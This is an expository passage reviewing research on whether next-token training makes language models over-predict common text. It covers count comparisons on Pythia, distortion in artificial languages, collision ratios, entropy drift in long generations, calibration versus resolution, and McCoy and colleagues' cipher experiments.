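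Izzo also checked whether he was using the right counts. During training, Pythia reads the corpus in separate blocks and predicts each token from only the earlier text in its block, so the loss is lowest when the model matches counts taken only from strings that begin a block. But the models were closer to the counts from the whole corpus, which draw on about 2,000 times as many examples. Counting only strings that began one token or 1,024 tokens into a block gave almost the same distances as counting only those at the start.

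### Close matches and noisy counts

For 20% of the sample, the distance was at most 0.0056. In the running example, this would mean giving A a probability between about 69.4% and 70.6%. Agreement generally improved with model size and further training, but the 12-billion-parameter model did worse than the trend on single-token contexts. The developers had set the starting values of the two largest models incorrectly, which may have affected their training.

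The closest matches are weaker evidence about mode-seeking than the headline figure suggests. In the best-matched tenth of the sample, the median context occurred about 22,000 times and had almost no entropy, because nearly every occurrence continued the same way. Many of these contexts are pieces of templates or code. For example, the fragment `ref-type="supplementary-` occurs 6.4 million times in the Pile with a single continuation. In such contexts, a model that matched the data would make the same prediction as one that always chose the most common token.

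A case like `-type="table-fn`, which occurs 5.4 million times, is more useful. The next token's entropy in the corpus is 0.52 nats, about the same as for a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 79% and 21%. The largest model's entropy was 0.53 nats, and its distance from the counts was 0.01. A mode-seeking model would have had clearly lower entropy.

A long tail of contexts at the other end of the sample has distances close to 1. Most of these mismatches come from noise in the counts. In the worst-matched tenth, the median context occurred twice and had an empirical entropy of zero, meaning that only one continuation appeared in the corpus. One example is a passage ending "there are some pretty serious challenges, like", which occurs once, though many other tokens could have followed. The model spread its probability about as widely as an even choice among 470 tokens, giving a distance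 of 1.00. The model's distribution almost certainly describes how English speakers would continue the passage better than the corpus count does.

Izzo looked for other causes of the mismatch as well:

- Models summarise a context in far fewer numbers than there are tokens in the vocabulary (2,560 in the 2.8-billion-parameter model). Izzo fitted the best possible predictions under this restriction alone, and they matched the sample far better than any real model did. The restriction might matter more across the much larger number of contexts that a model meets in training.
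- Chance in training also contributes. He compared models that had the same design but different random starting values and data order. Among the smallest models, the average distance between two training runs was greater than the average distance from the counts. Among larger models it was smaller, which suggests that more of their error is systematic.

### Frequent contexts with many continuations

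The popular argument is best tested on contexts that are frequent enough to give reliable counts and have many real continuations. Izzo found that even the largest model often had trouble reproducing the variety in these contexts. Among contexts that occur at least 10,000 times, the distance rose strongly with the entropy of the data. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and equals +1 when they are identical, was +0.81 for the 12-billion-parameter model.

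This correlation doesn't show the direction of the errors, because small errors in either direction add up when a context has hundreds of possible continuations, so the distance would tend to rise with entropy anyway. The entropies of the four examples that Izzo lists do show the direction. He took contexts of at least four tokens that occur at least 10,000 times and have an empirical entropy of at least 3 nats, and chose the four with the greatest distance. The last two columns below convert each entropy into the number of equally likely tokens that would produce it.

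| Context | Occurrences | Distance | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A run of tab characters | 20,855 | 0.80 | 420 | 672 |
| `@Expose`, then `private String` on a new line | 14,151 | 0.79 | 311 | 1,002 |
| `<type></type>` | 18,562 | 0.77 | 47 | 973 |
| "ISI" and a blank line | 33,697 | 0.76 | 299 | 685 |

In all four contexts, the model's distribution is more spread out than the data. The second context comes from Java code, just before the programmer names a variable. Programmers' choices vary about as much as an even draw from 311 tokens, but the model's prediction varies about as much as an even draw from 1,002. A mode-seeking model would have concentrated on a few popular names. Counts tend to understate entropy because they miss rare continuations, but with this many occurrences, that is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one for `<type></type>`.

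With only four examples, the model's predictions would be too spread out in all of them about one time in sixteen even if errors were equally likely to go either way. Izzo chose the examples for the size of their errors, so they may not be typical of frequent contexts, and three of the four are code or formatting rather than prose. He also describes a more general tendency for models that fail to match the counts to be highly uncertain rather than confidently wrong. But most of the poorly matched contexts are rare ones with noisy counts, where a model should be highly uncertain.

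High entropy also doesn't show where the misplaced probability went. A distance of 0.79 means 79% of the model's probability would have to move to match the data, which is much more than a slight flattening. After `private String`, the model might be spreading its probability over names common in Java generally and giving too little to names common after `@Expose`. That would be a form of reversion to common text without sharpening.

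Part of the difficulty may be that the test gives the model `@Expose` and `private String` with nothing before them, while in the corpus they nearly always follow other code. During training, the model would see them without earlier text only when they began a block, which should be about one occurrence in 2,049, or roughly seven of the 14,151. This would fit another of Izzo's findings, that among frequent contexts with high entropy, longer ones had smaller distances, with a Spearman correlation of −0.70 for the largest model. He suggests a different explanation, that a longer input may let a transformer express a wider range of distributions.

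### Coverage of the tests

Researchers can compare a model's predictions with counts from its training text only if that text is public, and for few models it is. Cao, Valiant and Liang studied four families of open models in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) and noted that only Pythia's training details were public. Pythia's largest version has 12 billion parameters and dates from 2023, so it is small and old by 2026 standards. Izzo argues that his conclusions probably extend to larger models because they held across a more than hundredfold range of sizes, but he acknowledges that they might not hold for frontier models.

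His method also works only for strings that occur in the training corpus. Most prompts longer than a sentence or so do not, so there are no counts to compare with.

Calibration tests need only a model's probabilities and some new text, so researchers have been able to run them on newer and larger models, including the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. But outside researchers can't run them on the base models behind the strongest commercial systems, because developers generally offer those systems only after post-training.

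These calibration tests and Izzo's comparison cover only single tokens or short answers. When a model continues from its own output, a small error at each step can grow. Cao and colleagues found that as the generated text gets longer, the entropy of base models' predictions rises further above their loss on human text.

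## Which way an imperfectly trained model errs

A model with limited data or capacity could overestimate or underestimate the probability of common text. This is hard to check with natural language, because nobody knows the true probability of a sentence. Researchers have therefore trained models on artificial languages whose probabilities they can compute exactly.

### Rare sentences in an artificial language

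LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, made such a language out of a language model. They trained a transformer with the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on 1.5 million sentences from the web, and then treated its output as the language that other models had to learn. They sampled a million sentences from it and trained new models on them, including GPT-2 networks of two sizes and an LSTM, an older type of network. Then they drew another 500,000 sentences and compared each one's true probability $p(x)$ with the new model's probability $q(x)$:

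$$\text{error}(x)=\ln q(x)-\ln p(x)$$

The new models gave most real sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. Rare sentences tend to be long, and errors add up over a sentence, but the shortfall in long sentences was greater than this accumulation alone would produce.

Part of this result was inevitable, because any imperfect model underestimates the probability of real sentences on average. The error averaged over sentences drawn from the language equals $-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which is negative whenever $q$ differs from $p$. The difference in error between common and rare sentences is more informative. The table below applies the same measure to three models in the running example, where the data are split 70/20/10. The last row shows an invented model that gives 10% of its probability to malformed continuations that never occur in the data.

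| Model's probabilities for A, B, C | Error on A | Error on B | Error on C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.907, 0.074, 0.019 (sharpened) | +0.26 | −0.99 | −1.69 | −0.19 |
| 0.523, 0.279, 0.198 (flattened) | −0.29 | +0.33 | +0.68 | −0.07 |
| 0.68, 0.16, 0.06 (10% on malformed text) | −0.03 | −0.22 | −0.51 | −0.12 |

LeBrun and colleagues found that models underestimate rare sentences and don't overestimate the most common ones. A mode-seeking model, like the sharpened model in the table, would overestimate the most common sentences, while a model that had only flattened its predictions would overestimate the rare ones. Their results look most like the last row of the table, where all the real continuations get too little probability and the rare ones lose the largest fraction.

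To find out where the missing probability had gone, they applied 30 random edits to each test sentence, one after another, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing a token each time. They scored all 15 million resulting strings. As the edits accumulated, the model's estimates went from too low to about right, then to much too high. Strings of randomly chosen tokens also got too much probability. These scores show that the model overestimated individual malformed strings, but not how much probability such strings received in total.

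### How rare text can lose while unlikely text gains

A model can give rare sentences too little probability and still spread its probability too widely, as the last row of the table shows. B and C together fall from 30% to 22%, so rare real text loses more than a quarter of its share. But everything other than A, including the malformed text, rises from 30% to 32%. Samples from this model would therefore contain the most common continuation slightly less often than the data do, and 10% of them would be malformed.

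Limited data can produce this pattern because a model has to reserve some probability for text it has never seen. The share of items so far that have occurred exactly once is a standard estimate of the chance that the next item will be new, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. LeBrun and colleagues applied this estimate to web text and found that the chance of meeting a new sequence of three or more tokens was still substantial after 10 million samples. A model with limited training can't exactly distinguish unseen sentences that belong to the language from strings that don't, so it gives some of the reserved probability to those strings.

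The course of training supports this explanation. By about the fifth pass through the data, the error on training sentences had fallen to nearly zero for both rare and common ones. The error on new sentences had not fallen that far, and the gap between rare and common ones remained. So the shortfall came from generalising to new sentences, not from the loss favouring common training sentences over rare ones.

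LeBrun and colleagues trained further models on 30 million sentences, drawing fresh ones throughout. The errors shrank at first as the models saw more data, then levelled off without disappearing. They were also smaller when the artificial language was more varied, which fits the researchers' conclusion that these models "spread probability mass too uniformly across the space of possible sequences". The researchers connect this to earlier work on translation models that gave a lot of probability to an empty translation.

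This may not apply to natural language. Later models train on far more than thirty million sentences, so the levelling off may be weak evidence about them. LeBrun and colleagues also acknowledge that the artificial language was probably less structured than English. They expected this to make it easier to learn, especially since some of the new models had the same design as the model that defined the language.

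### Collision probability

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, asked whether a model repeats itself more than its target does. Their measure is the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent draws from the same distribution are identical:

$$C(p)=\sum_i p_i^2$$

In the running example it is 0.54. The collision ratio compares the model with the data:

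$$R=\frac{C(q)}{C(p)}$$

A ratio of 1 means the model's output is as varied as the data. A ratio above 1 means it is less varied, which people call mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied, which is over-dispersion.

Chance affects training, since a different sample of text or different starting values would produce a different model. Skobelev and colleagues therefore looked at the average of $R$ over many training runs. Let $\bar q$ be the average of the models' distributions and let $b=\bar q-p$ be its bias. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so

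$$\mathbb{E}[R]-1=\frac{1}{C(p)}\Big[\underbrace{\textstyle\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(q_i)}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{\textstyle\sum_i b_i^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{\textstyle 2\sum_i p_i b_i}_{\text{alignment}}\Big]$$

The variance and the squared bias can only raise $R$, but the alignment term can have either sign. It is positive if the average model shifts probability towards the tokens that are most common in that context, and negative if it shifts probability away from them. The alignment term therefore bears most directly on the popular argument.

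The terms in this table are for the running example, after division by $C(p)$.

| Case | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Average $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the runs give 80/15/5, half give 60/25/15 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 1.03 |
| Every run gives 90.7/7.4/1.9 (sharpened) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 1.54 |
| Every run gives 52.3/27.9/19.8 (flattened) | 0 | 0.09 | −0.36 | 0.72 |
| Every run gives 10/20/70 (A and C exchanged) | 0 | 1.33 | −1.33 | 1.00 |

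In the first case, $R$ is above 1 although training doesn't tend to favour A, since half the runs give A too much probability and half give it too little. In the last case, $R$ is exactly 1 although the model is badly wrong. The ratio measures how concentrated a model's predictions are, but not whether they concentrate on the right tokens or on the common ones.

### Small models trained from scratch

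Skobelev and colleagues tested this on an artificial language with 1,024 tokens, in which each token depends on the 16 before it. In a typical context, the next token was about as unpredictable as an even choice among 177 tokens. Their network had about 6 million parameters, enough to represent the language exactly. They trained 100 models at each of 100 sample sizes, from 32,000 to 1 million sequences, with new data and new starting values each time.

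A randomly initialised network spreads its probability widely, so $R$ averaged only 0.24 before training. The average was still below 1 after training on the smallest samples. For most of the 10,000 models, however, it was above 1, which means they were less varied than the language. At first sight this supports the popular argument.

But the alignment term was negative at every sample size. Averaged over training runs, the models gave too little probability to the tokens that were common in context. Variance and squared bias made the models too concentrated, and both also arise when models put too much probability on the wrong tokens. Memorisation is a likely cause. Contexts of 16 tokens almost never repeat in this language, and a model that fits single continuations too closely becomes overconfident about whichever tokens happened to follow.

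This result and the finding of LeBrun and colleagues that models spread probability too widely can both hold, because collision probability depends mostly on the few largest probabilities, while entropy is also sensitive to a long tail of small ones. Suppose that 100 tokens are equally likely in the data, and a model gives 12% to one token and spreads the other 88% evenly over 1,000 tokens. Its collision probability is that of an even choice among 66 tokens, so $R$ is about 1.5 and the model is too repetitive by this measure. Its entropy is that of an even choice among 630 tokens, which makes it too random by that measure.

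It is also unclear how far the small models' overconfidence extends to large ones. The open base models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested were not overconfident overall. Izzo's comparison of Pythia training runs suggests that variance between runs matters less in larger models.

In a further experiment, Skobelev and colleagues deliberately biased a network of 28 million parameters towards common tokens by training it to concentrate on the 32 most frequent tokens of another artificial language, whatever the context. The average $R$ was then 5.2, and the alignment term was +2.4. They next trained copies of the network on between 500 and 1 million examples from the language. The alignment term was positive only between about 2,300 and 21,500 examples, and never exceeded 0.2, whereas the bias should have persisted or grown if cross-entropy training reinforced common tokens.

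With 500 examples, $R$ was still about 4.5, but the alignment term was already negative and nearly all the excess came from variance. Each of those models trained for 4,000 steps, so it saw every example at least eight times, which would encourage memorisation. Skobelev and colleagues say this starting point is arguably not a realistic model of pretraining. It is still a useful test of whether the loss preserves a bias towards common tokens.

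### Survey answers and computer programs

Skobelev and colleagues also fine-tuned four open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on answers to three large opinion surveys: the US General Social Survey (GSS), the World Values Survey (WVS) and the American National Election Studies (ANES). Each prompt contained a description of a person's demographic group, a survey question and the possible answers. For the human baseline, they calculated how often two different respondents from the same group gave the same answer. The table gives the median collision ratio before fine-tuning.

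| Model | GSS | WVS | ANES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

Three of the four models gave far less varied answers than people do, but all four had already been post-trained as assistants, so this result is not evidence about pretraining. Only the paper's experiment with randomly initialised networks bears directly on the errors that pretraining produces.

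The fine-tuning results are more relevant because fine-tuning used the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining. With more than about 3,000 examples, the median ratio came within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. With fewer examples, training could move the ratio further from 1. The smaller Qwen model's ratio on the GSS started at 0.99 and rose as high as 2.22 before falling.

That model also shows that a ratio near 1 doesn't guarantee a match with the human distribution of answers. Before fine-tuning, the median total variation distance from the human answers was at least 0.32 for every model on every survey, so at least about a third of the probability was typically on the wrong answers. After fine-tuning on all the data, the medians were between 0.06 and 0.11. Fine-tuning therefore moved the models much closer to the human distribution of answers, as well as to its overall variety.

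The same four models erred in both directions when they wrote programs. Skobelev and colleagues sampled 32 programs per problem from each model, using CodeNet, a collection of programming problems with human solutions. Long programs are almost never identical, so the researchers replaced exact matches with a similarity score based on the number of edits needed to turn one program's structure into another's. Before fine-tuning, the median ratios were 1.04 and 1.64 for the Gemma models and 0.74 and 0.84 for the Qwen models. After fine-tuning on human solutions, all four were between 0.91 and 1.01.

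Comparisons between models are less reliable here. The scores cover only valid Python output, and less than half of the Qwen models' output was valid before fine-tuning. The larger Qwen model also reasoned at length before answering by default, while the smaller one did not. But each model moved closer to the human level of variety after fine-tuning, including those that started out too varied. A loss that favored the most common answer should have pushed those models past the human level, towards repetition.

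### A bound that weakens with length

Skobelev and colleagues also proved that a model close enough to the data can't be far off in variety:

$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The proof starts from the fact that collision probability is the average, over pairs of independent draws, of a quantity that equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The average of any quantity between 0 and 1 can differ between two distributions by at most their total variation distance. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. A pair of independent draws has twice the KL of a single draw, which gives the bound. The same argument works for similarity scores between 0 and 1.

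The bound can be informative for a single token. When the running example is sharpened to temperature 0.5, the KL is 0.186, so the collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.43, and they actually differ by 0.29. But two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative once the KL reaches 1 nat.

The KL of a whole text is the sum of the expected KLs at each token, so a long text soon reaches that point. At an average of 0.01 nats per token, it takes 100 tokens. The lowest KL that Skobelev and colleagues measured in a check of 150,000 contexts in the first artificial language was 0.035 nats. Even at that level, the bound would become empty after 28 tokens. They acknowledge that the bound gives no useful information about their CodeNet results.

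The bound can also be too weak to be useful even when the KL is well below 1. In that language, the collision probability of a typical context is about 1 in 177. With a KL of 0.035, the bound allows a difference of 0.19, so the model could repeat itself up to about 34 times as often as the data does and still satisfy the bound.

A large KL over a whole text doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost rare text, though. Chen and colleagues trained models on a reasoning task with answers of different lengths. By the end of training, the KL over a whole answer grew in proportion to the answer's length, but the share of real answers to which the model gave far too little probability did not grow with length. So where the KL bound fails on long texts, researchers have to measure what the model does.

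### Why sampled text becomes more random as it gets longer

The best-documented error of base models on long texts is that they become too random, the opposite of what the popular argument predicts. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, compared a model's average loss on human text with the entropy of its predictions as it continued from its own output. The two should be about equal for an accurate model, a property called entropy calibration. GPT-2's loss on human text corresponded to an even choice among about 24 words at each step, while the entropy on its own long output corresponded to about 61. Three other models also became more random, though in the mildest case the figure rose only from 28 to 35.

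As a model generates text, its context increasingly consists of its own output, including any mistakes. An unusual token can create a context unlike anything in the training data. The model's predictions are less certain in such a context, so another unusual token becomes more likely.

Braverman and colleagues show with an extreme example that a low loss doesn't rule this out. In it, a model matches the language perfectly, except that before each word it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching permanently to random words. This adds at most about 0.001 nats per word to its loss on human text, an almost undetectable amount. Yet 63% of its 1,000-word texts would end in gibberish, and more than a third of its words would be random. The KL over the whole text is about 1 nat, the point at which the collision bound stops being informative.

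Cao and colleagues tested whether larger models drift less, using base models from four families with about half a billion to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model the beginning of a Wikipedia article, a story or a solution to a programming problem, and sampled continuations of up to 1,024 tokens. As the text went on, the gap between entropy and loss widened, mainly because the entropy rose. The loss on human text stayed level or fell only slightly.

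In a power-law fit of this gap against model size, the exponent for prose was around −0.05, so a model ten times as large would have a gap only about 11% smaller. For code it was around −0.3, so the same increase in size would halve the gap. In the newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the gap on prose shrank somewhat faster with size. Their exponents were about −0.13, so a tenfold increase would reduce the gap by about a quarter.

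Cao and colleagues suggest that the difference between prose and code comes from how many rare items each contains. In their simplified model, generation goes wrong whenever it produces a token that occurred only once in training. They assume that the frequency of the $i$-th most common token is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. After training on $m$ tokens, the probability of producing a token seen only once is then proportional to

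$$m^{1/\alpha-1}$$

For prose, $\alpha$ is close to 1, which makes the exponent close to zero. More training data makes some rare tokens familiar but introduces new ones at nearly the same rate. For the programming solutions, $\alpha$ was about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33, close to the measured value. With only three datasets, though, this match is weak evidence for the explanation, and Cao and colleagues say it needs testing on more. The effect of model size is also hard to separate from that of the training data, because only Pythia's training details were public.

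A model trained on cross-entropy need not drift. Braverman and colleagues showed that raising the probability of every whole text to a suitable power and then rescaling would correct the entropy without increasing the loss. Doing this exactly is impractical because it requires a sum over all possible texts. They also tried a correction that needs less computation, which accounts for how uncertain the model would be one step after each possible word. It made an LSTM's long output considerably less random. Cao and colleagues later proved that a step-by-step correction could remove the drift without raising the loss if one could accurately predict how much entropy would follow each token, but they describe their procedure as impractical too.

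### Why practitioners cut off the tail

People who generate text deal with the drift by making improbable tokens less likely or excluding them. Suppose that at each step, a model puts 1% of its probability on tokens that would derail the text. This error would hardly show in a test of single tokens. A 20-token answer would avoid such tokens 82% of the time, but a 500-token answer would avoid them less than 1% of the time. Removing the least probable tokens at every step prevents most of these failures and is much easier than working out which unlikely tokens are harmful.

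Cao and colleagues found that the temperature needed to make the entropy match the loss was similar for small and large models. This may explain why people still truncate about as much when sampling from large models as from small ones. Lowering the temperature also raised the loss on human text, because it took probability away from rare words that people do use. Instruction tuning also lowered the entropy and raised the loss on human text, and it left the largest models with too little entropy.

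Even a filter that removed only malformed text would change the balance between common and rare text. In the version of the running example where the model gives 10% of its probability to malformed text, it produces A 68% of the time, slightly less often than A appears in the data. After filtering and rescaling, A rises to 76%, leaving 18% for B and 7% for C.

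## Why a calibrated model can still give the common answer to an unusual prompt

A calibrated model can use every word at the right overall rate and still put common words where rare ones belong. This is the strongest argument for the popular claim that next-token prediction favors frequent text. Such a model has low resolution, which means its predictions differ too little between contexts that call for different words. At the extreme, a model that ignores context and always predicts corpus frequencies is calibrated but has no resolution.

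### Pooling two kinds of context

Suppose a model can't tell two kinds of context apart. A certain rare word comes next 90% of the time in 100 contexts of the first kind, and 2% of the time in 900 contexts of the second kind. The best single prediction for all 1,000 is the average rate, 10.8%.

| Contexts | True rate | True occurrences | Model's prediction | Expected occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
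| 100 where the word belongs | 90% | 90 | 10.8% | 10.8 |
| 900 where it rarely fits | 2% | 18 | 10.8% | 97.2 |
| All 1,000 | 10.8% | 108 | 10.8% | 108 |

This model passes a calibration test, because the word follows 10.8% of the contexts in which the model gives it a probability of 10.8%. The word's expected total of 108 occurrences is also correct. But the word appears 88% less often than it should in the contexts where it belongs, and more than five times as often as it should everywhere else. Someone who reads only the first 100 outputs will see the model fall back on common text. If a single common word has most of the remaining 89.2% probability, greedy decoding never produces the rare word.

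Cross-entropy does penalise this. Group the contexts by the prediction $q$ that the model makes for them, and let $r_q$ be the true rates within each group and $\bar p$ the overall rates. The expected loss then splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]=\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{uncertainty}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(r_q\,\|\,\bar p)}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(r_q\,\|\,q)}_{\text{miscalibration}}$$

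For a calibrated model, the last term is already zero, so the model can lower its loss further only by gaining resolution. If we count only whether the rare word comes next, the pooled model has a loss of 0.342 nats, compared with 0.121 nats for a model that separated the two kinds of context.

That is a large reduction in loss per context, but the training loss weights contexts by frequency. If these contexts make up a millionth of the training text, learning the distinction lowers the overall loss by only about 0.0000002 nats per token.

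The pooled model isn't mode-seeking in the sense used so far. Its predictions are less certain on average than the data, since 10.8% is closer to an even split than either 90% or 2%. Pooling can therefore both flatten a model's predictions and cause it to miss a rare word.

Some pooling is unavoidable, because most contexts occur only once in training and a model can learn from them only by treating them as similar to others. *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode* (Eikema, 2024) describes how this could work. A network turns each context into a list of numbers, and contexts with similar lists get nearly the same next-word distribution. This is useful for contexts like "He painted the old" and "He repaired the old". But a network may also group contexts because a few of their recorded continuations happen to overlap, or through accidents of training, and then some of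 them get a distribution that doesn't suit them. Eikema offers this as a hypothesis, without testing it, to explain why models spread their probability too widely.

### Why errors misplace common words instead of multiplying them

The total of 108 was correct because the example assumed the best single prediction. Under fairly mild conditions, training enforces something similar for every token in the vocabulary.

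In the last layer of many networks, the logit of token $i$ in context $c$ is $z_i(c)=w_i\cdot h(c)+b_i$. Here $h(c)$ is the list of numbers that summarises the context, $w_i$ is a set of weights, and $b_i$ is a bias term, a constant that raises or lowers the token's logit in every context alike. The gradient of the loss with respect to a logit is the model's probability minus the observed rate. Since $b_i$ enters the logit at every position, its gradient is the average of that difference over the whole training text. At an optimum the gradient is zero, so

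$$\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}q_i(c_t)=\frac{n_i}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of positions in the training text and $n_i$ is the number of times token $i$ occurs. Each token's average predicted probability equals its frequency in the training text. If a model gives "the" too much probability in some contexts, it must give "the" too little in others.

The weights satisfy a related condition. Suppose that one of the numbers in $h(c)$ is 1 in texts about chess and 0 elsewhere. When the gradient of the loss with respect to that number's weights is zero, every token's average predicted probability within the chess texts also matches its actual frequency there. These averages can be wrong only for groups of texts that the last layer doesn't mark in this way. In the pooling example, a number that marked the 100 unusual contexts would be enough to bring the rare word's probability back to 90% in those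 contexts.

The identity requires training to have converged without regularisation (a penalty that pulls $b_i$ towards zero). It also requires a bias term, which some designs leave out, although the output weights can replace it if some weighted sum of the numbers in $h(c)$ is constant. The identity applies only to predictions on the training text, and a model that continues from its own output soon departs from that text. It covers single tokens and not phrases, so a model could give "titan" the right average probability and still write "titan of industry" too often. It also applies only to probabilities before any decoding rule changes them.

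Within these limits, the identity rules out one version of the popular claim, that training inflates the probability of common words in all contexts. A model can still satisfy the identity while handling ordinary prompts well and giving ordinary answers to unusual ones.

### An altered puzzle as inference from a prior

Even a model that registers what is unusual about a prompt may give the common answer. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) alter a well-known puzzle about chameleons. The original puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. It asks whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and the proof takes some thought. The altered version changes 13 to 15, which makes the answer yes, because the purple and yellow chameleons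 can pair off and turn maroon.

Imagine that the training text contains 1,000 documents that begin much like this puzzle. In 990 of them the standard answer follows, and the other 10 are altered versions with answers of their own. Suppose that a changed number like this one appears in 8 of the 10 altered versions and in about 40 of the 990 standard ones, because people miscopy puzzles and retell them loosely. The change is then evidence of 20 to 1 for the altered reading, since it appears in 80% of one group and 4% of the other. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the odds before the change was seen:

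$$\frac{10}{990}\times 20=\frac{20}{99},\qquad \frac{20}{20+99}\approx 17\%$$

A model that predicts these documents perfectly gives the altered answer 17% of the time when sampled and never under greedy decoding. The evidence would have to favour the altered answer by 99 to 1 to make the two answers equally likely. A second, independent clue of the same strength, such as a sentence warning that the numbers are unusual, would raise the altered answer's probability to 80%. Adding such a sentence would therefore switch greedy decoding from always giving the common answer to always giving the altered one.

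The model in this example doesn't amplify the standard answer. It gives that answer a probability of 83% because that is how often the answer follows such openings in the documents. But a user who changed the number on purpose wanted an answer to the changed question, and to that user the model has reverted to the standard one. The popular claim is partly right, because a good predictor of text will often give the usual continuation when a prompt closely resembles familiar text, even if the loss has no bonus for common text.

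A prior should matter most when other evidence is weak. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) reports a small example. Published counts suggest that about 83% of uses of "may" express possibility, as in "it may rain", and most of the rest express permission. About 84% of uses of "must" express obligation or something close to it. Models trained to predict the next word of general text tended to favour the more frequent sense of each word, and for some models the link with frequency appeared only when the context gave no clue to the meaning. The study assumed that the models' training text had these proportions but did not measure them.

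### The evidence in *Embers of Autoregression*

McCoy and colleagues built their experiments on the same kind of reasoning, which they first set out in a preprint, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), before the journal version of 2024. They treat a model's task as finding the most probable output for a given input, and use Bayes' rule to break that probability into two factors:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\;\propto\;P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\times P(\text{output})$$

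One factor is the prior, which is how probable the output is as a piece of text. The other is the likelihood, which is how well the input fits that output. In a cipher, only one sentence fits a coded message, so a perfect likelihood estimate would be zero for every other sentence and the prior wouldn't matter. But a model's estimate is noisy, so several sentences keep some probability and the prior helps decide among them. According to the preprint, a model can behave as if it computed these two quantities without actually doing so.

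McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on coded messages, each made from an ordinary sentence with one word replaced by an improbable but grammatical one. Both models produced the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one. One message, once decoded, read "their names were chanted for security reasons". GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed", which differs by one letter and makes a more ordinary sentence. To use invented numbers, suppose that "changed" is 1,000 times as probable as "chanted" in that sentence, and that the model's reading of the coded letters favours "chanted" by only 100 to 1. Combining the two gives the correct word a probability of about 9%.

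The main experiments covered 11 tasks, most of which a simple procedure can solve regardless of the words involved. McCoy and colleagues gave them to chat versions of five models: Claude 3, Gemini 1.0, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They set the temperature to 0, which amounts to greedy decoding. They took high-probability sentences from an online news service and made medium-probability ones by replacing some of the words with unlikely words that kept the grammar intact. They then shuffled the words of the medium-probability sentences to make low-probability ones. Most conditions had 100 examples.

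In the headline result, GPT-4 decoded a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet. It scored 51% when the answer was a high-probability sentence and 13% when it was a low-probability one. The effect was larger in a task that required moving each "a", "an" or "the" in front of the word before it, where GPT-4 scored 83% on high-probability answers and 2% on low-probability ones. Only two combinations of model and task in this part of the study showed no significant effect, and in one of those the model scored zero throughout.

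How common the task was also mattered. A shift cipher works the same way whatever the shift, but people mostly write about shifts of 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages at each of these three shifts and fewer than 3% at each of the other 22. Some of its wrong answers at the rare shifts were famous quotations. For example, it decoded a sentence about a university professor as "To be or not to be". McCoy and colleagues expected something like this, because a model that can't interpret the input can rely only on its prior.

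The probability of the input mattered much less. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in the cipher, its accuracy was 21% for ordinary sentences and 11% for improbable ones. In most tasks the difference was small or absent. The exception was recalling the birthdays of public figures, which a model can't work out and must have learned from its training data.

These experiments show convincingly that errors lean towards probable text, but they are less informative about how strongly. At temperature 0, accuracy depends only on which answer the model rates most probable. If the model assigns the right answer a probability of 45% and a wrong one 55% on every item, it scores zero, and a modest improvement in its probabilities could raise its score to 100%. All five models had also been through post-training, which McCoy and colleagues left for later work. They conjecture that next-word prediction shapes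 models more than post-training does because it takes up most of the training. That may be true of GPT-4, but the experiments don't test it.

Relying on the prior isn't a mistake in itself. A human code-breaker who couldn't make out one letter would also guess "changed", and would usually be right. But a careful person can go back and check the letter.

### How far the effect has shrunk

Reasoning models can do something like that checking, because developers train them to work through a problem at length before they answer. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the study with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% on the least probable sentences to 92% on the most probable. It did far better than GPT-4 at both ends, but its gap of 45 points is no smaller than GPT-4's gap of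 38.

In o1-preview, the effect of task frequency had mostly disappeared. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%. The effect was partly hidden because some tasks were too easy to show a difference. When every word in a list began with "i", which makes sorting harder, the model did clearly better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also decoded shift ciphers better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12 when the sentences were less probable. It used far more hidden reasoning tokens on the rare versions of two tasks, even where its accuracy was the same.

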